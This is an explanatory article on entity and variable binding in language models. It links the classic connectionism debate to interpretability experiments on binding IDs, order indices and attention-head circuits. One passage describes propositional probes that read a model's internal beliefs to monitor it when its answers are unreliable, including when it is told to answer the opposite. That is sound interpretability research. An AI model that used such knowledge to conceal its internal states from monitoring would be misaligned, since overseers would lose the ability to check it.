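# Entity Binding in Language Models and the Question of Variable Binding

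## What role-filler structure is, and why neural networks were said to lack it

Binding, in cognitive science and in research on artificial neural networks, means representing which items belong together. A reader who sees "Alice lives in France, Bob lives in Thailand" and can later say where Bob lives has remembered which person goes with which country. Language models, the neural networks that produce the text in chatbots, can also answer such questions, and researchers have looked inside them to find out how. Their findings bear on an older dispute in philosophy and psychology. Logic and programming languages use placeholders such as x, and a rule about x holds whatever value x takes. From the late 1980s, several theorists argued that human thought has this kind of structure and that neural networks lack it unless someone builds a symbol system out of them.

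"Alice loves Bob" and "Bob loves Alice" contain the same three words but report different facts. A system that represents a sentence by switching on one detector per concept (ALICE, LOVES and BOB) would be in the same state after either sentence. Any later step that uses only this state, such as answering "Who loves Bob?", would have to give the same answer for both.

Theorists describe the missing information in terms of roles and fillers. A role is a position in a structure, such as the one who loves, and a filler is whatever occupies it, such as Alice. A representation has role-filler structure if it keeps roles and fillers distinct and records which filler occupies which role. A variable is a placeholder that can take any value of a given kind, and operations can refer to it without depending on that value. "The one who loves" behaves like a variable because the rule "if x loves y, then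 x cares what happens to y" applies to Alice and Bob in either order, and to people not yet mentioned.

### The argument of 1988

The best-known case that neural networks lack role-filler structure was made in 1988 by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Their paper, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argues against connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple units. Each unit sums the activity it receives over weighted connections and changes its state in response, and the network learns by adjusting the weights. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the rival view, which they called Classical, that the mind works on structured symbols, much as a computer does. Fodor had already revived the medieval idea that thinking takes place in a mental language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* treats his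 1975 book on the subject as the turning point in the idea's modern history.

Classicists and connectionists agreed that minds contain states that represent things, but disagreed about whether those representations have parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated the disagreement with two toy machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there, it writes P. The expression "A and B" contains the expression "A", and the machine's rule works by detaching that part. The connectionist machine has one node that stands for "A and B" and another that stands for "A", connected so that exciting the first excites the second. It reaches the same conclusion, but neither node is part of the other. A researcher may label the first node "A&B", but the parts of the label don't correspond to parts of the node, and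 the machine would run the same way under any other label.

From this contrast Fodor and Pylyshyn drew the two commitments that define a Classical system. First, its complex representations have constituent structure. They consist of simpler representations, and their meaning depends on what the parts mean and how they combine. Second, its processes are structure-sensitive, which means that an operation applies to a representation because of its form. For example, the rule that takes "P and Q" to P works on "A and B", even when A and B are themselves long expressions.

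A connectionist could reply that a network's representations have many parts, since a pattern spread over many units stands for each concept. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that a representation can be spread over many units without having constituents. It has constituents only when its parts also represent something at the same level, as the word "Mary" does in the sentence "John loves Mary". A single unit in a spread-out pattern may represent nothing.

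Some network modellers had proposed giving the system finer detectors, such as one for John as the agent of an action and another for John as its patient (the one acted upon). These separate "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", but Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that they fail when the system has to hold two facts at once. The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally switches on the features John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary switches on the same six, because the feature Mary-patient doesn't specify whether Mary is loved or hated.

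The example about countries has the same problem. Labeling Alice and Bob as residents, and France and Thailand as places of residence, does not specify who lives where. A system that stores several facts of the same kind needs something that links each resident to a particular place, in addition to role labels.

Modellers could enrich the features again, with one for being the agent who loves Mary and another for being the agent who hates Sally. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that the number of basic features would then grow to the order of the number of sentences in the language. They cited the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about as many well-formed twenty-word English sentences as seconds in the history of the universe. Even these features would not distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary." The way to avoid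 this growth is to build the features from reusable parts, but Fodor and Pylyshyn said a connectionist who does so has adopted constituent structure.

Their positive argument starts from systematicity, the fact that a mind able to think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". They contrasted knowing a language with memorising an enormous phrase book. Someone with only a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never show such gaps. If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, then thought has no such gaps either. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science states the general form, that anyone who can think a thought of the form aRb can also think the related thought bRa.

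Constituent structure explains why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, so whoever has the parts and the means of combining them can think both. If each thought were an unstructured node, having one would give no reason to expect the other. Similarly, people who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer it from "P and Q", and a single rule that detaches a conjunct explains why. A network of unstructured nodes could just as easily simplify premises with one, three or five conjuncts and fail on those with two, four or six.

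The argument assumes that thought is systematic. For adult humans, the evidence comes from the sentences people produce and understand, and from introspection. Animals provide neither, so Fodor and Pylyshyn considered what animals can learn. They were prepared to bet, without firm evidence in 1988, that an animal able to learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square. Some philosophers have since doubted that even human thought is as systematic as the argument assumes.

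The conclusion is a dilemma. If a network proposed as a theory of thought lacks structured representations and structure-sensitive processes, it leaves systematicity unexplained. If it has them, it is a Classical system built out of units and connections, and the network describes only how the hardware realises the symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to networks as implementations of symbol systems. They observed that a VAX, a common computer of the time, is also a network that passes excitation between threshold elements, but it is an ordinary symbol-processing machine at the level where it handles representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the two options eliminative connectionism, which replaces symbols, and implementationist connectionism, which realises them. McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* (2009) restates the same dilemma, that a network theory either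 fails as an account of cognitive architecture or offers no alternative to the language of thought.

Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing in the network framework requires a network to behave systematically, not that no network can. Anyone can build one that has a node for bRa whenever it has a node for aRb. Whether an explanation must meet so high a standard is disputed. Other replies deny that the two options are the only ones. Several connectionists held that a network can have structured representations that are not Classical. The best-known example is Paul Smolensky's tensor products, which store a whole structure in one vector.

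The dilemma concerned theories of the human mind, and it has less force when applied to a trained language model. A psychologist whose network turns out to implement a symbol system has gained no new theory of thought, but finding that a language model implements one would be a discovery, because nobody wrote the symbol system into it. The account of what a network would need to have applies unchanged to language models.

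### Variables, memory and tokened parts

Later writers made that account more exact. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the psychologist Gary Marcus required operations over variables, meaning that a system must be able to apply a relation such as "the output is the same as the input" to any value, including values unlike those it has met. He trained simple networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. People who see such examples readily copy 1111 as 1111, but the networks tended to produce 1110. During training, the output unit for the last digit never had to be on, and learning adjusted the connections into that unit separately from those into the other output units, so what the networks learned about copying the other digits did not transfer to the last one. Marcus limited his criticism to networks of this design. He recalls in his preface that audiences kept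 taking him to argue against all forms of connectionism, even though he repeatedly said otherwise.

Randy Gallistel and Adam Philip King argued in their 2009 book *Memory and the Computational Brain* that some animal behaviour requires a memory with the abilities of a computer's. Scrub jays, for example, bury food in many places and later recover it. To do this, they argued, an animal must be able to write a value into a location, keep it there and read it out when another computation needs it. A system without such a memory needs a separate state prepared in advance for every value it might have to remember. For binding, this adds the requirement that a variable's value can be replaced and that later operations find the new value where the old one was.

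In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to proposals such as Smolensky's with a stricter definition of a constituent. They wrote that one expression type is a Classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". A representation is tokened when an actual instance of it occurs. Whenever "John loves Mary" occurs in a system, an instance of "John" must therefore occur too, as it does on paper and in a computer's memory. A code from which "John" must be recovered by further computation does not meet this condition. Some defenders of the language of thought consider the condition too strict, because they hold that putting symbols side by side is only one physical way of realising constituents.

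In the most recent of these accounts, *The Best Game in Town* (2023), Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum surveyed evidence from perception, infants, animals and adult reasoning, and listed six properties that mark a representational format as language-like: discrete constituents, role-filler independence, predicate-argument structure, logical operators, usefulness for inference, and abstract content. They relax the earlier scheme by treating none of these properties as necessary. They expect the properties to cluster, so that finding some in a system raises the chance of finding the others, but they allow that different species, or different systems in one mind, may have different subsets. They consider systematicity good evidence for a language of thought but not part of its definition.

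Role-filler independence is second on their list. The role of agent stays the same whether John or Mary fills it, and "John" stays the same symbol whether John is agent or patient. Phillips (2024), in *A category theory perspective on the Language of Thought*, uses notation familiar from logic and programming. Loves(John, Mary) and Loves(Mary, John) contain the same symbols, and position inside the brackets encodes the role, so taking the first item returns the lover in either case. Some structured representations lack this independence. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues give the example of a map, on which moving the marker for a tree also changes the place the marker represents.

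### Six requirements

These works yield six requirements that we can use to evaluate a mechanism inside a language model. No single author lists all six, and a philosopher with other interests would draw up a different list.

1. Role-filler independence, from Quilty-Dunn and colleagues. The internal code for a role must stay the same when the filler changes, and the code for a filler must stay the same when its role changes. A model with one code for Alice-who-loves and an unrelated code for Alice-whom-someone-loves would fail.

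2. Argument structure, from Fodor and Pylyshyn and, under the name of predicate-argument structure, from Quilty-Dunn and colleagues. The representation must specify a relation and which item fills each of its slots. A mark showing merely that Alice and Bob belong together is not enough, because it leaves open who loves whom.

3. Causal use, from Fodor and Pylyshyn. They required that the structure of the symbols be what makes the system behave as it does. A structure that a researcher can detect, but that plays no part in producing the answer, does not count.

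4. Reassignment, from Gallistel and King's demand for read/write memory. When the text continues "Bob then moved to Peru", the model must be able to attach a new country to Bob, and later questions must retrieve Peru without disturbing the entry for Alice.

5. Generality, from Marcus and from Fodor and Pylyshyn. The mechanism must work for names and countries that the model has not met in combination, and it must extend from two pairs to many.

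6. Constituent tokening, from Fodor and McLaughlin. Whenever the complex representation is present, its parts must be present too, as instances in their own right.

Generality is the requirement that calls for the most care in judging evidence. People lose track of long or deeply nested sentences, but Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed such failures to limited memory and attention, and held that the underlying competence is unlimited. They supported this by noting that people do better with more time or with pencil and paper. A language model that handles three pairs and fails at twenty may likewise have a general mechanism but too few resources, or it may have a narrower mechanism that happens to give the right answers for short lists. An error count cannot decide between these explanations, but the kind of error and an examination of the mechanism itself can help.

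Fodor and Pylyshyn also judged architectures by whether their memory could be expanded. A computer that works on a tape can be given more tape without changing its program, whereas adding units to a network changes its connections and therefore the machine. A language model needs no new connection weights to read a longer text, so the objection does not apply to it in this form. This does not settle how much of the longer text the model can use.

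Constituent tokening is the one requirement that experiment alone may not settle. Researchers can measure whether a code for Alice occurs inside a code for a pair, but they also have to decide what counts as "inside" when both codes are long lists of numbers. The remaining four properties of Quilty-Dunn and colleagues are not separate requirements, because tokening already covers discrete constituents, while logical operators, use in inference and abstract content concern what a system does with items after binding them.

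### How a language model handles a sentence

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that appeared in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer of the network in turn computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the token's residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Given "Alice lives in France, Bob lives in Thailand. Bob lives in", a competent model gives "Thailand" the highest probability.

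Each layer contains two kinds of operation. One works on each token's vector separately. The other, attention, is the only operation that moves information from one token to another, so any link between Bob and Thailand that draws on both words has to pass through it. Attention works by matching. From the vector of token i the layer computes a query, qᵢ, and from the vector of every token j up to and including i it computes a key, kⱼ, and a value, vⱼ. Queries and keys are shorter vectors of the same length d. The weight that token i gives to token j is

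wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d),

where qᵢ·kⱼ is the dot product, large when the two vectors point the same way, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens available, so that the weights add up to 1. Token i then receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose that only two earlier tokens are in play and that their scaled scores are 3 and 0. The weights come out at about 0.95 and 0.05, and nearly everything that token i receives comes from the better match. A layer runs many such operations side by side, each with its own way of computing queries, keys and values. Researchers call them attention heads.

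This machinery differs in one respect from the networks of 1988, in which the strength of each connection between nodes was fixed after training. Fodor and Pylyshyn stressed that the links in connectionist diagrams could not serve as general pointers that take on different functions as needed. A transformer's weights are also fixed after training, but they determine how to compute queries and keys, so which token receives information from which depends on the input text. Attention could in principle serve as a pointer, but only experiments can show whether a trained model uses it that way.

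### Presence and use: probes and patches

Researchers have two main ways to find out what a vector in the residual stream encodes, and the linear probe is the simpler one. They run the model on many texts, record the vector at a chosen token and layer, and train a classifier to predict some property from a weighted sum of the vector's numbers. They then test the probe on new texts. If it predicts Bob's country from the vector at "Bob" well above chance, the vector contains that information in a form that is easy to read out.

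Finding information with a probe does not meet the third requirement, because the probe is the researchers' tool and plays no part in the model's computation. A vector with thousands of numbers carries much information that later layers don't use. Information about the country may be present at "Bob" simply because attention mixes information from many tokens, while the model produces its answer from some other place. A successful probe lets a researcher label the vector, but as Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out about labelled nodes, the label doesn't affect how the machine runs.

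Activation patching, which some papers call an interchange intervention, tests whether a model uses the information in a vector. Researchers take a vector from the model's run on one input, substitute it for the corresponding vector in a run on another input, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. If the answer changes, the model's own later layers used the vector to produce the output.

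An invented example shows what such a test can reveal. The main input is "Alice lives in France, Bob lives in Thailand. Alice lives in", and the correct next word is "France". The other input is "Carol lives in Peru, Dan lives in Japan. Dan lives in", and the correct next word is "Japan". The researchers copy the vector at the final "in" of the Carol-and-Dan text, after some middle layer, and insert it at the same place in the run on the Alice-and-Bob text. If the model still answers "France", the vector at that layer does not yet carry what decides the answer. If the model answers "Japan", the vector already contained the answer, and later layers only passed it on. If the model answers "Thailand", which appears nowhere in the Carol-and-Dan text, the vector must have carried something like "the country in the second pair", which later layers applied to the Alice-and-Bob text. Only this last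 outcome points to a code that behaves like a variable, with a content separable from any particular value.

A careful experiment therefore uses inputs for which the rival hypotheses predict different words. If both texts had contained the same two countries, either a transferred word or a transferred position could have explained the answer.

Patching a whole vector also replaces everything else the vector encodes, so a change in the answer does not by itself show which part was responsible. Researchers therefore often replace only part of the vector, such as its component along one direction. Patching may also combine vectors that never occur together in ordinary use, and the model can respond to such a mixture differently from how it normally works. A patch that changes nothing is weak evidence as well, since the model may hold the same information at several tokens and answer from a copy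 that the researchers left in place.

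## Binding IDs: how a model marks which attribute belongs to which entity

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a language model links items by giving them matching internal tags, and they tested this mainly by activation patching. In their main task, the text states that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and the model has to say which city Bob lives in. They call the people entities and the countries attributes. The model's weights can store the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but the model can learn where Bob lives only from the text, so the link between Bob and Thailand must lie in the vectors it computes as it reads.

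Most of their experiments used LLaMA-30b, an open model from Meta with roughly 30 billion weights. For each measurement they generated 100 texts, asked about both people in every text, and checked whether the model gave the right capital a higher probability than the other capital. They corrected for any consistent preference for the first or second answer before comparing the probabilities. Random guessing would score 0.5.

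### The hypothesis and its two predictions

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a model links entities to their attributes with abstract tags, which they named binding IDs. On their account, if a text says that Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, the model sets up one tag for each pair. The vector at "Alice" encodes both Alice and the first tag, and the vector at "France" encodes both France and the first tag. Bob and Thailand get the second tag in the same way. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the tag at "Bob" and retrieves the attribute with the same tag. The tag contains nothing about the particular name or country, so Carol and Peru would receive the same tag as Alice and France if they came first in another text. A model could instead store the information that Alice lives in France in the vector at "France", or it could store no link and, when asked about Alice,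 pick the country nearest to her name.

Feng and Steinhardt also made the stronger claim that only the item and its tag matter in these vectors, so nothing else in the vector at "France" should affect the answers. This claim leads to two predictions, which they called factorizability and position independence.

Factorizability means that an attribute's vector can be moved from one text to another, where it binds to the entity with the matching tag. Suppose a second text puts Carol in Peru and Dan in Japan. The vector at "Peru" should encode only Peru and the first tag. If researchers substitute it for the vector at "France", the model should now treat Alice as living in Peru and answer "Lima". If the vector instead encoded that Peru is Carol's country, the substitution should not lead the model to place Alice there.

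Feng and Steinhardt made such replacements at every layer at once. Changing the vector at "France" would normally also change the vectors at "Bob" and "Thailand", because later tokens take in information from earlier ones. They therefore held the text's other vectors fixed, so that the replacement could act only through the model's handling of the question. They found that the token just after a name carries part of the name's binding information, and from then on they treated the two tokens as a unit.

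The results matched the prediction. After they replaced the first country, the model answered a question about the first person with the new country's capital, and its answers about the second person did not change. When they replaced both the name and the country of the first pair, the model answered a question about the new person with the new country's capital. When asked about the original person, whose vector was now gone, the model gave nearly equal probabilities to all the candidates.

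This experiment can't show whether the model matches tags or uses location, because the imported vector is in the same position as the old one. A model that picked the nearest country would also pass the test. The second prediction, position independence, addresses this. If the model matches tags, moving the vectors around in the text should not change the answers.

LLaMA's design lets researchers change a token's apparent position without changing its vector. Some transformers add a token's position to its vector at the start, but LLaMA rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position each time a layer computes attention. Feng and Steinhardt shifted the positions of the vectors for Alice and Bob step by step until the two had traded places. The model's answers about who lives where hardly changed, although they would have switched if position alone determined them.

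Moving the countries produced a small, gradual shift in probability toward whichever country came later, no matter which person the question named. Feng and Steinhardt treated this as a bias, not as evidence about binding. LLaMA's position encoding tends to weaken attention to distant tokens, which would favour later items in general. Their reading is reasonable because a shift that is the same for both questions can't encode who lives where, and correcting for it recovers the right answers.

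The test does not rule out tags based on order of mention. The model computed the vector for Bob when Bob came second, so such a tag would have moved with the vector, and the tags do track order of mention to a considerable degree. Position independence rules out only the idea that the model uses current position when it answers.

### Adding and subtracting tags

Moving whole vectors leaves open how the tag and the item combine. Feng and Steinhardt proposed the simplest possibility, that they add. For an entity e and an attribute a in pair number k,

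vector at the entity = f_E(e) + b_E(k),

vector at the attribute = f_A(a) + b_A(k).

Here f_E(Alice) is the part of the vector that represents Alice wherever she appears, and b_E(1) is the form of the first tag used for names. The form used for countries, b_A(1), may be a different vector. Addition is enough because each token has its own vector, so no vector has to hold two pairs. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested models on sentences that do put two pairs on one word, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", where "food" belongs with both people. Open models performed near chance, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded.

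Nobody can observe f and b separately, since the model stores only their sum. The difference between two tags is easier to get at. If the same country appears in the second pair of one text and the first pair of another, then subtracting its two vectors cancels the country and leaves

Δ_A = b_A(2) − b_A(1).

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the binding vectors of the first and second countries by subtracting the first country's vector from the second's. They averaged the result over 500 samples with varying countries, so that the effects of the particular countries cancelled out. They estimated Δ_E, the corresponding difference for names, in the same way.

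The difference vectors let them exchange tags without touching the items. In the example, they add Δ_A to the vector at "France" and subtract it from the vector at "Thailand":

France: f_A(France) + b_A(1) + Δ_A = f_A(France) + b_A(2),

Thailand: f_A(Thailand) + b_A(2) − Δ_A = f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1).

The text still puts Alice in France, but Thailand now has Alice's tag. If the hypothesis is right, the model should say that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the names' tags instead should have the same effect, because Alice would then have the second tag and match Thailand. If the researchers make both swaps, Alice and France share the second tag, Bob and Thailand share the first, and the original pairing should return.

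The table gives accuracy measured against the original text, so a score near 0 means the model almost always chose the other person's city.

| Tags exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

If the intervention had only damaged the vectors, the score would have moved towards 0.5. Scores near 0 mean that the model systematically paired people and countries in the reverse of the way the text did. The combined exchange in the last row is also hard to explain as damage, because it changes twice as many vectors as either single exchange and yet restores the right answers. When Feng and Steinhardt repeated all three exchanges with vectors of the same length pointing in random directions, accuracy stayed at 0.97 or above.

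The measure compares only the capitals of the countries in the text, so it doesn't show how often the altered model would have preferred a word other than these capitals.

In a harder version of the task, the model had to reason from the altered pairing. The text again said which country's capital each person lived in, but the question then listed the favourite colours of the people living in various cities and asked which colour one of the two people liked. The model had to get from Elizabeth to France, then to Paris, then to a colour. Feng and Steinhardt used the larger LLaMA-65b, which scored 0.73 and 0.79 on the two people without intervention, between 0.24 and 0.28 after either exchange alone, and 0.71 and 0.77 after both. The effect and the model's performance without intervention were both weaker than in the basic task, but exchanging tags changed the result of a multi-step inference,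 not only the retrieval of a stored word.

### The binding subspace

Feng and Steinhardt next asked which vectors can serve as tags, using LLaMA-13b to save computation. From texts with three pairs, they estimated how the second and third tags each differ from the first. These two differences span a plane, and any point in the plane is a candidate tag.

They then took a text with two pairs and subtracted the difference vectors from the second pair, so that both people and both countries carried the same tag. As expected, accuracy fell to chance. Finally, they added one candidate point to the first pair and another to the second, and tested whether accuracy recovered.

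The model's accuracy stayed near 0.5 when the two points were close together, but it answered reliably when they were far apart. This held for points between the estimated tags and for points well outside the triangle that the three tags form, although the model may never produce such tags when it reads ordinary text. Vectors in random directions did not work as tags. The usable tags thus fill a continuous region within a small set of directions, which Feng and Steinhardt called the binding subspace.

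Unlike the symbols in Fodor and Pylyshyn's tape machine, which are either the same or different, tags can be more or less alike, and the model confuses tags that are too similar. The model might therefore run out of sufficiently distinct tags, though experiments with two pairs do little to test this.

The geometry also suggests how the model compares tags. Feng and Steinhardt guessed that particular attention heads do this, since attention already matches queries to keys. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, later found heads that fit this guess in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. They gave the model texts that put nine objects in nine labelled boxes, then asked which box held a particular object. In the queries and keys of these heads, the part that encodes a pair's place in the list usually took up only two or three dimensions.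 Swapping that part between two boxes' keys moved only some of the attention from the right box to the other one, because the same heads also matched on which object the question named.

### Other tasks and other models

Feng and Steinhardt built four more tasks to test whether the tag works beyond names and capitals. One gives the same facts in a parallel sentence, with both names first and both countries after them, to check that the tag doesn't simply mark items that share a sentence. Another pairs people with foods. A third pairs colours with shapes and asks which shape has a given colour, so the entity is an adjective and comes after its attribute. The last pairs people with one-sentence biographies, from which the model must infer an occupation.

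They then tested whether tags from one task work in another. In a capitals text with three pairs, they subtracted the tag differences estimated on capitals, which left the model near the chance accuracy of about 0.33. They then added the differences estimated on another task.

| Task that supplied the tags | Accuracy on capitals |
|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.88 |
| Parallel sentence | 0.87 |
| Foods | 0.80 |
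| Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| Biographies | 0.47 |
| Nothing added back | 0.30 |
| Random directions | 0.31 |

Tags from the colours task, which involves no people or places, restored most of the accuracy. This suggests that the model uses the same set of directions for tagging whatever the topic. A plausible explanation for the weak result from biographies is that a biography runs over many tokens, while the procedure looks for the attribute's tag at only one. Feng and Steinhardt had not expected swaps on the attribute side to work in that task.

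They also tried texts that join three items, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts. Samuel from Italy likes swimming." They asked for each kind of item in turn. Exchanging tags again lowered accuracy to between 0.00 and 0.03, and exchanging both sets restored it to 0.99 or more. This is less of an advance on pairs than it may appear, because one of the three items was always the same in both statements, here Italy, so the model needed to match only the other two.

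The swap worked across LLaMA and Pythia, a family of open models built in a range of sizes for studying scale, and it worked more reliably in larger models. Smaller models showed little sign of the tags, but every sufficiently large model in both families had them. Feng and Steinhardt found this encouraging for interpretability, since one might expect larger models to be harder to understand. They also speculated that separately trained models may converge on the same way of representing facts, though two families of similar design are weak evidence of this.

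### Direct binding

Models can also bind without these tags. Feng and Steinhardt found an exception in a multiple-choice task about film reviews. The text lists two options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", then gives a review, and the model must answer with the letter of the right option. Because the options come first, the model must store which letter goes with which word before it knows which it will need. LLaMA-30b couldn't do the task in this unusual format, so Feng and Steinhardt used tulu-13b, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

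They compared this text with one in which the letters were swapped, so that A stood for "Negative" and C for "Positive". If the model used binding IDs, the vectors at "Negative" would encode that word and the first tag in both texts, so copying them from one text to the other should change nothing. But copying the vectors at the very end of each option, the last fragment of the word and the white space after it, switched the answers almost completely. Those tokens are identical in the two texts, so the difference must have come from the letter, which earlier layers had already moved into the vectors. Feng and Steinhardt called this direct binding. The vectors at the letters themselves no longer mattered.

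Direct binding is relevant to Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to networks that use a separate detector for each combination. A vector that stands for "Negative, labelled A" might be an unstructured code of that kind, or it might contain the word and the letter as separable parts. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it copies the whole vector. It shows that a model can solve a binding problem, at least one with two options, without an abstract tag.

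### Reading out propositions

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) use the binding subspace to read from a model's internal vectors how it has interpreted a text, as propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Peru). This could help where the model's own answers are unreliable. Their model, Tulu-2-13b, is a successor to the one in the film-review task. It uses tags to bind attributes to entities, so training a model to follow instructions does not by itself replace tags with direct binding.

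Each text described two people, each with a country, a favourite food and an occupation. Linear probes first detected which names, countries, foods and occupations the text mentioned, and at which tokens. The procedure then assigned each country, food and occupation to the name whose vector was most similar to its own within the binding subspace.

This required a more accurate map of the subspace than the difference vectors gave. Feng and colleagues took a text with two name-country pairs and moved both tags to the midpoint between them, so that the model could only guess. They then shifted one name's vector in one direction and its country's vector in another, shifted the other pair the opposite way, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. It should rise only when the two directions match as tags. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of this probability,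 summarises which pairs of directions match, and its strongest directions give the subspace. Only 50 of 5,120 dimensions were needed. Swapping just those components between two names switched their countries, and this worked even with a third person, although the researchers had computed the Hessian from texts about two.

The readout recovered propositions accurately from simple texts. Feng and colleagues scored it by dividing the number of propositions shared by the readout and the truth by the number that appeared in either. It scored 0.99 on the template sentences that had supplied its training data, 0.90 on the same facts rewritten as short stories, and 0.78 on Spanish translations of the stories. Asking the model directly gave 1.00, 0.98 and 0.78. When a random set of fifty dimensions replaced the binding subspace, the readout scored about 0.3. When the instruction "Always answer the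 opposite" was placed before the template texts, the model's own answers fell to 0.49, but the readout stayed at 0.99 because the model still represented who lived where.

The readout's similarity measure did not clearly separate the second and third people in a text, perhaps because some of the fifty dimensions have nothing to do with binding. Exchanging their tags still worked. Word order also interfered with the readout. Feng and colleagues tried texts that introduce Alice and Bob and then say where "the latter" lives before saying where "the former" does. The readout got both countries right in 44 per cent of these. Independent guesses would succeed 25 per cent of the time, and matching purely by order would never succeed, so the subspace seems to mix the meaning of the sentence with the order of its words. The model itself had trouble with a similar construction, which suggests that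 the mixing happens in the model and is not just a flaw in the probe.

Binding IDs meet the requirement of causal use. They are also good evidence of role-filler independence and of generality across tasks, though only for lists of two or three. They are weaker evidence of argument structure, because a shared tag shows that Alice and France belong together but not how they are related. Philosophers can also dispute whether such a tag is a role.

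## Finding the answer by order of mention

Swapping binding IDs changes which country a model gives for which person, but it doesn't show what the IDs encode. In a list of pairs, the simplest thing they could encode is a number for the order of mention, with Alice and France first and Bob and Thailand second. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found such a number in several families of open models and changed the models' answers by editing it.

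### The order index

Dai and colleagues mainly used texts that put seven objects in seven boxes. One might begin "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and end with "Box Z contains the", where the correct next word is "coffee". They collected the vector at the box letter in the final sentence of 1,000 such texts, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors varied most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, such as the eighth, the vectors lined up along the first direction by order of mention. Boxes mentioned second in their texts sat together whatever their letters, next to boxes mentioned third. Dai and colleagues call a box's place in this order its ordering ID, though order index is a plainer name.

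The letter in the final sentence comes after the whole list, so its position can't indicate that Box Z came first. The model must have brought the number forward from the box's first mention.

They tested whether the model uses the index by moving the layer 8 vector at the final "Z" along the direction in equal steps. In one text, the answers changed as follows.

| Steps added | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
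|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object that many places after the coffee | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The one miss, at three steps, happened because each index covers a range of values along the direction, so a step of fixed size sometimes stays within one range or skips over another. Averaged over many texts, each object's score peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched its place in the list. The same happened in texts where people sold, moved or pushed the objects.

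In an ordinary list, boxes mentioned later are also farther from the start of the text. Dai and colleagues separated order from distance by adding filler such as "I will find out that" at the front, which shifts every token without changing the boxes' order. A box's value along the direction correlated strongly with its order and hardly at all with the length of the filler.

This fits the position independence that Feng and Steinhardt reported, because an index that the model stores in the vector while reading survives a later change of position. They studied how the model uses the stored vectors, not how it builds them. Dai and colleagues measured vectors only in the question, so they didn't observe the numbering as it happened either. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, comes closer. They kept the order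 in which a text introduces its items and shuffled the later mentions. The structure of the index was robust to the shuffling, which suggests that it follows the order of first introduction rather than the surface order of the words.

In one control, the text mentioned the same objects and boxes without putting anything in a box ("I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E"), and the indices of objects and boxes still agreed almost as closely as before. The model seems to number items whether or not the text relates them, so the index alone doesn't record that the apple is in the box. The index does reflect the relation in some texts, though. When several objects shared a box, so that the count of objects exceeded the count of boxes, an object still tended to lie closer to its own box along the direction than to other boxes.

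### From the question to the answer

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, had already traced how LLaMA-7B gets from the question to the object in the same kind of seven-box text. For example, the text says that the apple is in Box F, and the model has to complete "Box F contains the". Working backwards from the output, the researchers replaced the signal that one attention head sends to another with the signal from a text with random boxes and objects. They kept the connections whose replacement most reduced the probability of the right object, then dropped heads that contributed little. This left 72 heads in four groups, which work in sequence.

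1. Five heads, the Structure Readers, work at the "F" in the list and gather information from the statement around it.
2. Twenty heads, the Position Detectors, work at the "F" in the question and copy the information from the earlier "F".
3. Seven heads, the Position Transmitters, copy it on to the last token, "the".
4. Forty heads, the Value Fetchers, also work at the last token. They use the information to form their queries, attend to "apple" and copy the object into the output.

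When the researchers replaced each of the other heads' outputs with its average, accuracy stayed at 0.66, the same as the full model's. Random sets of the same number of heads scored 0.00, and guessing among seven objects would score 0.14.

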